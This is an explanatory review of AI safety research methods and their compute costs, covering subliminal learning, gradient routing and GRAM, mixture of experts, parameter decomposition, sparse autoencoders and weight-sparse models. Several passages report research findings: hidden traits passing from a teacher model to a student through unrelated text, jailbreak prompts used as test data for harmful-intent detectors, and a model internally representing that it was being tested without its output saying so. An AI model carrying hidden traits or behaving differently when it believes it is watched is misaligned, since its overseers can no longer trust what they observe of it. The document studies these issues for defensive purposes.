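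*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation. A prompt about cats has nearly the same effect on the teacher as adding a fixed set of numbers, a *steering vector*, to its activations. The prompt slightly changes which number sequences the teacher writes. A student with the same starting parameters can imitate those changes by learning a similar vector, which also affects how it talks about animals. In a network with different starting parameters, the same vector would probably have a different effect, which would explain why subliminal learning is strongest when teacher and student come from the same model.

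Context distillation works under almost the same conditions. Askell and colleagues trained a 52-billion-parameter model to imitate a prompted copy of itself, and half of the text was not specifically related to assistants. The setup was deliberate, and the student was trained on the teacher's probabilities as well as the text. But if a prompt's influence can pass through unrelated text, so can a fault in the teacher that its developers have not noticed.

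Starting the student from random parameters offers some protection against subliminal learning, because the student no longer shares the teacher's starting point, but it takes more compute than starting from a trained model. The protection may also be incomplete. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites transfer between different models when the training questions covered a broad range of subjects.

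It is unclear how much this threatens ordinary distillation. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) notes that inherited traits can disappear when the system prompt changes between training and testing. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added parameters. If that is right, companies that train all of a student's parameters may face less risk.

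Existing ways of preventing the transfer generally require developers to know which trait to look for. Inoculation prompting, for example, adds the prompt that produced the trait to the student's training examples. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* describes a way to identify an unknown trait by comparing the changes in the student's LoRA parameters with directions that represent words in the original model. This method works without the training data, so a developer could use it to check a distilled model before release.

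## Models built from separable modules

Unlearning is hard because an ordinary network doesn't store its knowledge of a subject, such as viruses, in one place. Training adjusts nearly all the parameters on every text, so knowledge of viruses shares parameters with knowledge of grammar and geography. Safety researchers would prefer a model that divides into parts, so that people could inspect a part on its own, delete it, or switch it on only for trusted users.

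Modular models can also save a lot of compute, but almost all of the saving comes from *mixture of experts*, a design engineers developed for efficiency. Safety researchers' additions mainly reduce the compute needed for one kind of safeguard.

### Total and active parameters

Besides attention, each layer of a Transformer has a feedforward network, which processes each token separately. A mixture-of-experts model replaces the single feedforward network with several, called *experts*. A small *router* scores the experts for each token $x$, and only the $k$ with the highest scores run:

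$$y = \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{top } k} w_i(x)\, M_i(x),$$

where $M_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$ and $w_i(x)$ is the weight the router gives it. The idea dates from 1991, and Noam Shazeer, Geoffrey Hinton and others used it in 2017 to build very large language models.

FlexOlmo, a 2025 model from the Allen Institute for AI, has 37 billion parameters. Each layer has eight experts, four of which run for any token, so 20 billion parameters are active per token. If the shared parts have $s$ billion parameters and one expert has $e$ billion across all layers, then $s + 8e = 37$ and $s + 4e = 20$, which gives $e = 4.25$ and $s = 3$. At two operations per active parameter, a token takes about 40 billion operations, compared with 74 billion if all eight experts ran. Adding eight more experts would bring the total to 71 billion parameters and add almost nothing to the compute per token, but whoever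 runs the model would need enough memory to hold all the parameters.

In *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (Yang, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025), an ordinary mixture of experts with 180 million active parameters reached a perplexity of 18.4 on web text. Dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, reached 22.8 with 124 million parameters and 17.2 with 354 million. The mixture therefore came close to a dense model that uses about twice as much computation per token.

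However, the router learns only to improve predictions, so it may send texts about viruses to several different experts. Deleting one expert is therefore not guaranteed to remove any particular subject.

### Choosing where a network learns

*Gradient routing* lets developers make that choice. In ordinary training, a model predicts the next token and then works backwards through its layers to compute gradients, which show how changing each parameter would change the error. The method that Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Gradient Routing* leaves the prediction alone and alters the backward step:

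$$\frac{\tilde{\partial} L}{\tilde{\partial} v} = \sum_{u} \alpha_{(v,u)}\, \frac{\tilde{\partial} L}{\tilde{\partial} u}\, \frac{\partial u}{\partial v}.$$

Here $L$ is the error, $v$ is a number computed inside the network, and the $u$ are the numbers computed directly from $v$. The developer sets the weights $\alpha$ separately for each piece of training text. Setting them all to 1 gives ordinary training. A weight of 0 stops any correction from passing back along the link between that $u$ and $v$, so the parameters behind $v$ learn nothing from that text through that link.

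In one experiment, Cloud and colleagues wanted a 28-million-parameter model of children's stories that knew nothing about forests. Stories that mentioned forests, trees or woodland made up a fifth of the data. The procedure has three steps:

1. *Expand.* Add extra neurons to some of the layers.
2. *Route.* Train the model from scratch, with all neurons taking part in every prediction. Ordinary stories update everything. On selected words in forest stories, the original neurons in those layers learn at a reduced rate, or even a negative one, which leaves most of the learning to the extra neurons.
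3. *Ablate.* Delete the extra neurons, then train briefly on ordinary stories to repair the damage.

When the researchers had labelled every forest story, filtering those stories out of the training data produced the model that was hardest to retrain on forests. But when some labels were missing, gradient routing removed more of the model's ability to predict forest stories than filtering did, even after retraining on 64 of them. A filtered model still learns about forests from the unlabelled forest stories. In a routed model, the extra neurons already predict those stories fairly well, so little error remains for the other neurons to learn from. Cloud and colleagues call this *absorption*. Routing also made the model worse at other stories, especially when they routed more data.

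In a larger test, on a model with 700 million parameters, the researchers routed 20 tokens such as "COVID" and "RNA" to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the prediction error by 1.69 on texts related to biological weapons and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so at first it damaged the whole model. The researchers repaired the model with 32 steps of training on web text, then tried to restore its knowledge of biology with two examples. After that, the error was still 0.18 higher on the biology texts and 0.03 higher on web text, which correspond to perplexities about 20% and 3% higher than before the deletion. The lasting effect was therefore greater on biology, but much smaller than the initial increase.

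None of this saves compute, though one toy experiment did save supervision. A program moving around a five-by-five grid had to reach a diamond and avoid a ghost, but the reward distinguished the two in only some of the games. Cloud and colleagues routed diamond-seeking and ghost-seeking to separate experts, then used only the diamond expert. With 5% of squares supervised, this did about as well as other methods did with six times as much supervision.

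### One training run for five models

Researchers judge methods of removing dangerous knowledge from a model by how they compare with leaving dangerous texts out of training. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026) presents leaving them out as a tamper-resistant safeguard for openly released models. But each training run produces one model with one set of abilities, so a company that wanted to offer advanced virology only to a vetted laboratory would have to train two models.

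AE Studio, the company that had urged researchers to look for negative alignment taxes, worked with Anthropic on a way to avoid the second run. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. Their method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), keeps a full-sized feedforward network in each layer, the *core*, and adds a small module for each restricted subject. The layer's output is

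$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i\, E_i(h_{\text{in}}),$$

where $E_1$ is the core, which is always on, and each other $m_i$ is 1 or 0 depending on whether module $i$ is on.

For a batch of virology text, the core and the virology module make the prediction together. The module learns from every such batch, while the rest of the network learns from only some of them (half in the main experiment). For a batch of general text, everything outside the modules learns. In a fifth of these batches, a randomly chosen module also takes part and learns, which trains the model to work with or without modules. After training, the developer deletes the modules that a given group of users should not have.

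Roland and colleagues score each model by its *compute ratio*, the fraction of an ordinary model's training run needed to reach the same prediction error. A score of 0.7 means the model predicts as well as the ordinary one did after 70% of its training. The table gives the scores of 26-million-parameter models on children's stories, with four of 48 topics restricted.

| Method | General text | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after retraining |
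|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Separate filtered models | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Filtered model with LoRA | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Unlearning after training | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM is almost indistinguishable from the filtered models. However, removing a topic reduces a model's performance on it less than one might expect. Stories about aliens, for example, use much the same language as other stories, so even a model that never saw a topic scores 0.78 on it.

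Developers can adjust how strictly a subject is confined to the module. When the rest of the network learned nothing from restricted text, the scores were 0.88 for topics kept and 0.69 for topics removed. When the rest of the network learned from all the restricted text, the scores were 1.04 and 0.89, respectively.

The more realistic test used models with 800 million parameters and 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers. The restricted subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code, with about 40 million tokens each. GRAM again matched filtering closely, and its general performance was near that of the ordinary model. Fine-tuning on half a million tokens of a removed subject restored about as much ability in that subject as it did in a filtered model, whereas it mostly reversed unlearning done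 after training.

GRAM's results tracked those of filtering across seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Scores on removed subjects, measured relative to an ordinary model of the same size, fell as the models grew, but Roland and colleagues point out that the larger models are still better at those subjects in absolute terms. The two largest sizes had only one run each. At 5 billion parameters, GRAM also looks unusually good at the subject it kept, which the team attributes to a change in how they combined batches during training.

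GRAM did best when labels were missing, because of the absorption effect. With half of the labels missing, 400-million-parameter models scored 0.60 on removed subjects with GRAM and 0.85 with filtering (lower is better). General performance was slightly lower with GRAM (0.96 against 0.99).

### What the fivefold saving is measured against

One GRAM training run replaced five filtered runs, cutting training compute by a factor of five. Four modules can be combined in 16 ways, so a company that wanted all 16 versions would cut its training compute by a factor of 16. Virology performance held steady when all four modules were on, although the model had never trained with that combination.

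But companies don't normally train their best model five times, and GRAM saves no training compute over a single ordinary run, because Roland and colleagues gave both the same amount. On general text, GRAM's score of 0.94 amounts to losing about 6% of that compute. GRAM also takes slightly more computing resources to run. Each module adds 49 million parameters to a model of 800 million, or about 6%, and storing all four adds about 25%, whereas storing five separate models would add 400%. GRAM therefore makes a safeguard much cheaper, but it doesn't make the model itself cheaper or more capable.

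Developers can also build separable modules without gradient routing. They can train one model without the restricted texts, then use LoRA, an efficiency technique, to train a small set of added parameters for each subject. In the 800-million-parameter test, this did about as well as GRAM for the same compute. It did worse when several sets of added parameters were active at once, and it didn't solve the problem of missing labels, on which it scored 0.85, like filtering. I think missing labels are the more important problem, since no company can expect to label every dangerous passage in its training data.

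Removable modules also predate gradient routing. DEMix, published in 2021, gave each subject its own expert and disabled that expert to approximate a model without the subject. On the children's stories it scored only 0.25 for general text and 0.18 for topics kept. Its experts had no shared core, so each had to learn basic language from its own small share of the data. The safety work solved the problem of restricted texts that are rare and poorly labelled.

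The conference abstract of *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* calls its method, GRAM, a "gradient-routed mixture-of-experts". GRAM runs its whole core on every token, so it lacks the compute savings that a mixture of experts gets from skipping most of its parameters.

According to Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, the company has not used GRAM in any Claude model and is not sure it ever will. The team measured only how well models predict text and doesn't know whether the separation lasts through the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Some dangerous knowledge may also be too entangled with ordinary knowledge for any method to separate the two.

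### Experts that people can read

Modules would also make a model easier to inspect if each did a single recognisable job. Neurons in a dense model often respond to several unrelated concepts. Yang and colleagues point out that a mixture of experts is mathematically the same as one very wide feedforward network in which most neurons are zero for any given token. They expected neurons in such a network to be more specialised, because there are more of them and fewer interfere with each other.

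The tests used models that predict chess moves, because what their neurons detect can be checked against the actual board. *Coverage* measures how well single neurons detect facts about the position, and *reconstruction* measures how well the board can be recovered from the neurons. All the models in the table have the same number of active parameters.

| Model | Prediction error | Coverage | Reconstruction |
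|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.213 | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Ordinary mixture of experts | 0.212 | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| MoE-X | 0.211 | 0.428 | 0.840 |
| Monet (better of two versions) | 0.210 | 0.312 | 0.528 |

Yang and colleagues designed MoE-X so that its experts set negative activations to zero and its router gives priority to the experts with the fewest estimated active neurons. Ordinary expert routing accounts for nearly all of the improvement in coverage and about half of the improvement in reconstruction. Most of the rest comes from zeroing negative activations, which cut the average number of active neurons from about 4,091 to 166. Software could in principle skip the zeros to run faster, but the team measured accuracy and interpretability, not speed.

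With equal compute per token, making the experts readable had little effect on accuracy. Total training compute may have differed, because MoE-X started from the weights of a trained dense model.

Monet (Park and others, 2024) uses many very small experts and is designed to give each a single concept. On this test it predicted moves slightly better than the dense model but was less interpretable. Yang and colleagues suspect that its way of choosing experts ties their scores together, so they can't specialise independently. This is a rival team's test on chess, so it is weak evidence of how readable Monet is as a language model.

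Expert routing, which engineers adopted to make models cheaper, also makes ordinary language models easier to inspect. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could often detect a concept almost perfectly from a single neuron in a mixture-of-experts model, but did poorly with single neurons in dense models.

### Experts with different owners

*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) uses removable parts for another reason, which is to let hospitals, publishers and companies help train a model on data that they can't share or may later want to withdraw. Each owner trains an expert separately, starting from a public model with 7 billion parameters and making a second copy of its feedforward networks. Only the copy and its router entry learn from the private data. Because every owner trains alongside the same frozen public expert, the separately trained experts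 work together when combined.

Removing an expert completely removes the influence of its training data, because no other parameters learned from that data. This separation is stricter than in GRAM, where the core learns from some of the restricted text. Removing the expert trained on news made the model worse at writing news but hardly changed its other scores.

In a test with four expert modules, FlexOlmo averaged 47.8 across 24 tasks. A mixture of experts trained on all the data together scored 46.3 with the same training compute and 51.5 with twice as much. Keeping the data separate therefore did little harm to performance, and may have improved it slightly at equal compute.

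Shi and colleagues added experts for mathematics and code to a strong model already trained on 4 trillion tokens. The resulting FlexOlmo model averaged 52.8, against 49.8 for OLMo-2 7B, a dense model trained further from the same starting point with equal training compute. But FlexOlmo used 2.5 times as much inference compute, and a dense model with that much compute per token might have closed the gap. Shi and colleagues say their main goal was modularity rather than efficiency.

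### Looking for modules in a finished network

All these methods define the modules before or during training. *Parameter decomposition* instead looks for parts that an ordinary network has formed by itself. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) tested it on toy networks and listed the compute it requires among the things to improve. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) extended it to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters.

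They write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces,

$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^{\top}.$$

Each piece detects one pattern, $V_c$, in the incoming activations and adds one pattern, $U_c$, to the output in response. A second network learns to predict which pieces the model needs for each token. Training encourages the model to use as few pieces as possible, and requires the output to stay nearly the same when an adversary removes any combination of the pieces predicted to be unnecessary.

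The model ended up with about 10,000 pieces in use, and an average token needed 205 of them, or 2%. The decomposed matrices hold about 28 million parameters. Each piece has at most 768 + 3,072 = 3,840 numbers, so 205 pieces have fewer than 800,000. If someone knew in advance which pieces a token needed, this part of the model would require less than 3% as many multiplications.

Nobody knows which pieces to run before running the original model, because the network that picks them reads that model's activations. Running only the chosen pieces also makes predictions much worse. Bushnaq and colleagues got a model about as good as the original had been after 8–27% of its training, depending on how they applied the selection.

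The supposedly unneeded pieces also affect the model's output. When an adversary searched for 20 steps for a harmful combination of them to remove, the removal changed the output moderately, but after a 320-step search it destroyed the output. Parameter decomposition has so far saved no compute, and a developer who used it to choose which pieces to delete could not yet be sure how the remaining model would behave.

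## Sparse representations and sparse weights

Parameter decomposition searches a network's weights for separate parts. Most researchers who decompose trained networks have searched the activations instead, using a tool called the *sparse autoencoder*. Something is sparse when most of its numbers are zero. The sparse methods built for interpretability have mostly required extra compute, although a sparse model ought to need less compute as well as be easier to read, because multiplying by zero is wasted work. The best-supported saving is in searching large collections of text and images, where engineers adopted a safety team's method.

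### More features than dimensions

At each layer, a Transformer represents a token as a list of $d$ numbers, or a point in $d$-dimensional space. Researchers usually picture a *feature*, a property the network represents, as a direction in that space. At most $d$ directions can be mutually perpendicular, so if a network has more than $d$ features, some of their directions must overlap. The hypothesis that networks represent more than $d$ features in this way is called *superposition*, and it would explain why single neurons often respond to unrelated things.

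Overlap does little harm when few features are active at once. Suppose a network stores three features in two dimensions, 120 degrees apart:

$$f_1 = (1,\ 0), \qquad f_2 = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \qquad f_3 = (-0.5,\ -0.87).$$

The network reads a feature by taking the dot product of the activation with the feature's direction and setting negative results to zero. If only $f_1$ is active, the three dot products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so the network recovers it perfectly. If $f_1$ and $f_2$ are both active, the activation is (0.5, 0.87) and the dot products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. The network still finds the right features, but at half their strength.

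A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the full set of features. It is a second network, trained on the activations of a model that stays fixed. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, described a version that OpenAI's Superalignment team used on GPT-4:

$$z = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}})\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{pre}}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2.$$

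The encoder $W_{\text{enc}}$ gives the activation $x$ a score for each of $n$ features, where $n$ is much larger than $d$. The top-k rule keeps the $k$ highest scores and sets the others to zero. The decoder $W_{\text{dec}}$ adds up the directions of the chosen features, weighted by their scores, to produce the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. The offset $b_{\text{pre}}$ is also learned. The loss is the squared distance between $x$ and $\hat{x}$.

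With the three directions above as the dictionary, $k = 1$, no offset, and $x$ = (0.9, 0.2), the scores are 0.9, −0.28 and −0.62. The top-k rule keeps only the 0.9, so the reconstruction is (0.9, 0) and the loss is 0.2² = 0.04. Training adjusts the directions to make this loss small over billions of tokens. It doesn't label the features, so people or other models have to work out what each one means from the texts that activate it.

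Earlier autoencoders used a penalty on the total size of $z$ instead of a fixed $k$. The penalty kept most features at zero, but it also shrank the ones that should have been active. The top-k rule avoids this shrinkage. Makhzani and Frey introduced it in a 2013 paper, well before anyone applied it to language models.

### What a large autoencoder costs

Gao and colleagues trained their largest autoencoder, which had 16 million features, on 40 billion tokens of activations from one layer of GPT-4. OpenAI has not published the width of that layer. If it were 12,288, as in GPT-3, the encoder and decoder together would have about 390 billion parameters, more than twice as many as GPT-3.

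Much of this capacity can go to waste because features stop activating, or "die", during training. Without precautions, up to 90% of the features in an autoencoder died. An earlier autoencoder trained at Anthropic had 34 million features, of which only 12 million were still alive. Gao and colleagues reduced the share of dead features to 7% in their largest autoencoder by initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and adding a loss term that trains dead features to account for what the live ones missed.

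For autoencoders trained on GPT-4, the number of training tokens needed grew roughly as $n^{0.65}$, where $n$ is the number of features. An autoencoder with ten times as many features needs about 4.5 times as many tokens and about ten times as much computation per token, so the total computation rises about 45-fold. Larger language models also need larger autoencoders to reach the same accuracy, which increases the computation further.

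Even the largest autoencoder left out a good deal. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations at that layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the model's predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The same autoencoder scores 98.2% on a more common measure, which compares this damage with the damage from setting every activation in the layer to zero. Zeroing the layer harms the model so much that almost any reconstruction scores well.

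Lucius Bushnaq, who later worked on parameter decomposition, had complained about such scores. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024), he estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders usually cuts a model's effective training compute to less than a tenth or even a hundredth. He argued that papers hid this by reporting prediction error on a linear scale, although a rise from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0. Leo Gao basically agreed. Following a computation through several layers requires inserting several autoencoders, which may do further damage.

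Companies would serve customers from the original model rather than the reconstruction, and running the autoencoder alongside it adds computation but doesn't reduce performance. But the 10% figure means that much of what GPT-4 uses to make its predictions is missing from the features that people study.

### Which zeros a chip can skip

Whether sparsity saves time depends on where the zeros are.

| What is sparse | Example | Effect on speed |
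|---|---|---|
| Features | A sparse autoencoder | None for the model, which runs in full; the autoencoder adds work |
| Activations | MoE-X, the chess model with about 166 active neurons | Possible with special software, because the zeros move with every token |
| Weights, with zeros scattered anywhere | OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers | Usually slower than a dense model of equal ability |
| Weights, with two zeros in every four | A pattern that recent Nvidia chips support | At most twofold for the multiplications, and less in practice |
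| Whole experts | Mixture of experts | Large, because each expert that runs is an ordinary dense network |

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, explain why scattered zeros speed up computation so little. An Nvidia H100's Tensor Cores, which multiply large, solid blocks of numbers, do about 989 trillion operations a second, while its other circuits do about 60 trillion. Tensor Cores can't pick single weights out of a block, so skipping scattered zeros requires the slower circuits. By those figures, skipping zeros could be faster only if fewer than about 6% of the weights were nonzero. The OpenAI team found that in practice the threshold was below 1%.

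Special chips would help, but Gao and colleagues don't expect them to close the gap. A chip that sends each weight to its own destination needs space for the wiring, which leaves less room for arithmetic.

### Transformers with few connections

The OpenAI team accepted this drawback to get models they could interpret. They trained small Transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A neuron with so few connections can't easily spread a concept across many others.

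To test this, the team wrote 20 simple tasks and searched for the smallest part of the sparse model, or circuit, that could do each one. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted text equally well. One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In its circuit, one neuron detects the opening mark, and another is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the string. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections.

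Another circuit tracks how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal from opening brackets over the text. The team inferred that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close the wrong number of brackets. Long lists did cause this error, both in the sparse model and in dense models of similar ability. This is good evidence for the explanation, and it also revealed a weakness in models that nobody had analyzed.

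Weight-sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. In Jan Leike's terms, that is an alignment tax of at least 9,900%. Gao and colleagues say such models are unlikely ever to reach frontier capabilities. They suggest building a series of them up to the level of GPT-3. A sparse model at that level would take between 3 × 10²⁵ and 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train, if the same ratio held and the dense equivalent took as much compute as GPT-3 did. Keeping the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights is also an unsolved problem.

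Another use, which takes less compute, is to train a sparse model alongside an existing dense one and learn maps between their activations. In a small test, researchers changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and mapped that change onto the dense model, which became much more likely to write the other type. This method might help explain how a leading model handles a narrow subject, such as deception, without replacing the model.

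Later work supports the gain in readability. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the surviving weights can be explained individually, a far larger fraction than in dense models. This work is about explaining the weights and does not reduce the compute penalty.

### Reasoning for a dollar

Wang, Asilis and colleagues (2025) at the University of Southern California make the boldest claim of a saving from sparse autoencoders. In *Resa*, they report eliciting strong mathematical reasoning from a small model for about $1 and 20 minutes of training on two graphics processors.

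They started with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations of one middle layer while the model read questions and final answers, with no reasoning in between. They then froze the autoencoder, inserted it after that layer, and trained small LoRA adapters so that the model's predictions would be the same with and without it. Finally, they removed the autoencoder, so the finished model takes no more compute to run. The scores below are averages over six tests of mathematics and science.

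| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 41.2 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on the same answers | 39.0 |
| Tina-STILL, trained by reinforcement learning | 48.2 |
| Resa with a general-purpose autoencoder | 45.0 |
| Resa with an autoencoder trained on the starting model | 48.1 |

Wang and colleagues report a cost saving of more than 2,000-fold, with over 97% of the performance of a model trained by reinforcement learning. The 97% is consistent with a comparison to DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, which scored 48.7 against 47.4 for the matching Resa model. Tina, the model in the table, was much cheaper to train. Its early versions took less than an hour on two processors that rent for about $1 an hour each. At that rate, the final version, after 2,000 steps, would have cost less than $100. Compared with Tina, Resa would cut the cost by a factor of tens, saving less than $100.

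The scores are also noisy. Two of the six tests have only 30 questions and another has 40, so a single AIME question moves the overall average by more than half a point. Chance could easily shift a model's average by two points. When Wang and colleagues took the autoencoder from versions of Tina trained for 1, 10 and 50 steps, the results were 47.7, 45.3 and 49.3. Training is unlikely to have removed reasoning ability in nine steps and then restored it in the next 40.

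They also repeated the procedure at 26 layers. All the resulting models beat the starting model, with scores from 45.5 to 49.4, so the improvement doesn't depend on one lucky run. But all 26 were compared with a single measurement of the starting model, and that score may have been low by chance.

It is less clear that the autoencoder's features contributed to the improvement. Wang and colleagues counted "reasoning features", which activated only at the markers around the model's thinking. The best layer had none, and the layer with the most, five, scored 47.7. They fitted three-peaked curves to the feature counts and the scores and found that the peaks lined up, but this is weak evidence because there were only 26 scores and they were noisy.

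Their simplest baseline, ordinary fine-tuning, teaches the model to answer without reasoning, so it unsurprisingly did worse than no training at all. A better control would insert random noise, or an untrained dictionary of the same size, and train the adapters in the same way. None of the experiments in their cost breakdown includes such a control. If noise worked equally well, the gain would come from making the model robust to a disturbance, not from sparse features. Anyone could test this, since the team released its code and models and a full run with evaluation costs about $5.

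### Shorter codes for search

The case for sparse codes is stronger in search engines. A search system can turn every document into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for similar documents. It compares the query's embedding with the stored ones, and shorter lists make this faster. The usual way to shorten them is *Matryoshka representation learning*, which trains a model so that the first 64 or 256 numbers can be used without the rest. OpenAI and Google both offer embeddings of this kind.

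In *Beyond Matryoshka*, Wen, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduce *contrastive sparse representation*, which trains a sparse autoencoder on an embedding model's output without changing the model itself. The autoencoder encodes each document as a list of 16,384 numbers, of which only 32 are nonzero. An extra loss term pushes the codes of different documents apart, which also reduces the number of dead features. Storing only the nonzero values and their positions, at two bytes each, takes 128 bytes per document, compared with 8,192 for a full embedding of 4,096 numbers.

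In the table, each score is an average over three datasets, and search time is relative to the sparse code.

| Embedding | Numbers used | Search time | Classification | Clustering | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NV-Embed-V2, full length | 4,096 | 37.6 | 88.5 | 56.0 | 61.5 |
| Stella, shortened (Matryoshka) | 256 | 2.6 | 84.4 | 52.4 | 56.7 |
| NV-Embed-V2, plain sparse autoencoder | 32 | 1.0 | 83.6 | 52.8 | 50.1 |
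| NV-Embed-V2, contrastive sparse code | 32 | 1.0 | 86.5 | 55.2 | 55.6 |

Wen and colleagues claim a 61-fold speedup on text at matched performance, and 69-fold on images. But their timings for text show a 37.6-fold speedup, and the sparse code scored below the full embedding on all nine datasets. It lost two points on classification and six on retrieval, where people most want fast search. On retrieval, the shortened Stella embedding scored slightly higher than the sparse code but took 2.6 times as long.

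The comparison with Stella doesn't separate the effect of the shortening method from the quality of the underlying model. The sparse codes were also trained on other examples from each test dataset, which gave them an advantage. A test on images better isolates the shortening method, because both methods used the same ResNet-50 network. In nearest-neighbour classification, the sparse code was more accurate than the Matryoshka one at every length, and by more than 20 points at the shortest lengths.

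The 37-fold speedup applies only to the comparison step, so the speedup for a whole search service would be smaller. The system still has to run the full embedding model on every query. The baseline also compares the query with every stored item, which large search engines commonly avoid by using an approximate index.

This is nevertheless the clearest case in which safety work on sparse autoencoders fed into an efficiency method. Wen and colleagues took the top-k autoencoder and the remedy for dead features, including the default settings, from OpenAI's 2024 paper. The idea of sparse coding is much older, so without that paper they would probably have needed only a different remedy for dead features. *Unlocking Multimodal Document Intelligence* (2026), a survey of document search, lists their method and a successor from 2026. This shows that others are building on the work, but the survey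 does not replicate the speedups.

### Where simpler methods won

Interpretability researchers had hoped that if an autoencoder found the concepts a model really uses, it would help with practical tasks, such as spotting dangerous requests. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this on Gemma 2, a model with 9 billion parameters.

The researchers wanted to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including those with *jailbreaks*, text designed to get around a model's refusals. They trained detectors on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 others, which came from different datasets and used new jailbreaks. They expected a detector built from a few clear concepts to handle this change better than an ordinary linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the raw activations.

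The probe scored above 0.999 on the new prompts, where 1 means it ranks every harmful prompt above every harmless one. No single autoencoder feature could fit the training examples. About 20 features together could, but they did worse than the probe on the new prompts. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed about half the gap.

A further test showed that the autoencoder had lost useful information. Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstructions instead of the original activations. The probe's score was almost unchanged on familiar prompts but fell by 0.04 to 0.05 on the new ones.

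Other groups found similar results. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) could not find a way to consistently improve a set of simpler methods by adding autoencoders to it. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, they recall that they kept being fooled by promising results at first, and that the improvements disappeared once they found a strong baseline. Resa's main baseline is weak, so Resa also needs to be compared with a strong one.

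The Google DeepMind team made basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, but they did not call the tool useless, and it had helped in their own project. One of the best features for telling harmful prompts from harmless ones turned out to detect question marks. Only the harmless dataset contained questions, so a detector could have scored well by learning punctuation. The team corrected the data before training the probe, which means the autoencoder contributed to the probe's excellent result. However, Kantamneni's group had found similar faults using simpler tools.

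*Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, by Peng, Movva and colleagues, bases its reply on this kind of case. An autoencoder is useful when nobody knows what to look for, because it produces a list of candidates without labelled data. Someone who already knows can collect examples and train a probe instead. This distinction fits most of the results on both sides. It also limits how much autoencoders can save, since a company that monitors every conversation for a known danger will prefer a probe.

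The reply depends on the candidate features being real. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested this assumption on artificial data with known features. Three of four leading autoencoder designs recovered only 7–9% of those features, although their reconstructions accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well using features that the network doesn't have.

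### Sparse autoencoders in 2026

Laboratories still use sparse autoencoders, but they expect less of them. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) explained that Google DeepMind's team had given up ambitious reverse-engineering to work directly on safety problems. Lindsey (2026) announced a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The Anthropic team had long aimed to break models down completely into interpretable components, and now gives more weight to work that could help with safety within 18 months. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) still called the autoencoder a valuable tool.

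*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer tool from the company that doesn't use a dictionary. One copy of a model learns to describe an activation in words, and another learns to rebuild the activation from that description. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions helped auditors find cases in which the model internally represented that it was being tested but its output didn't mention it. Writing a description with a full-sized language model takes far more compute than scoring a list of features, so this tool also requires extra compute to make a model easier to understand.

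In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire questions whether networks need untangling at all. He argues, as a working hypothesis, that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition. People could make sense of almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image model. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, they could make sense of 99–100% of them. The Information called the research controversial and reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, took a particular interest in it during talks with Goodfire.

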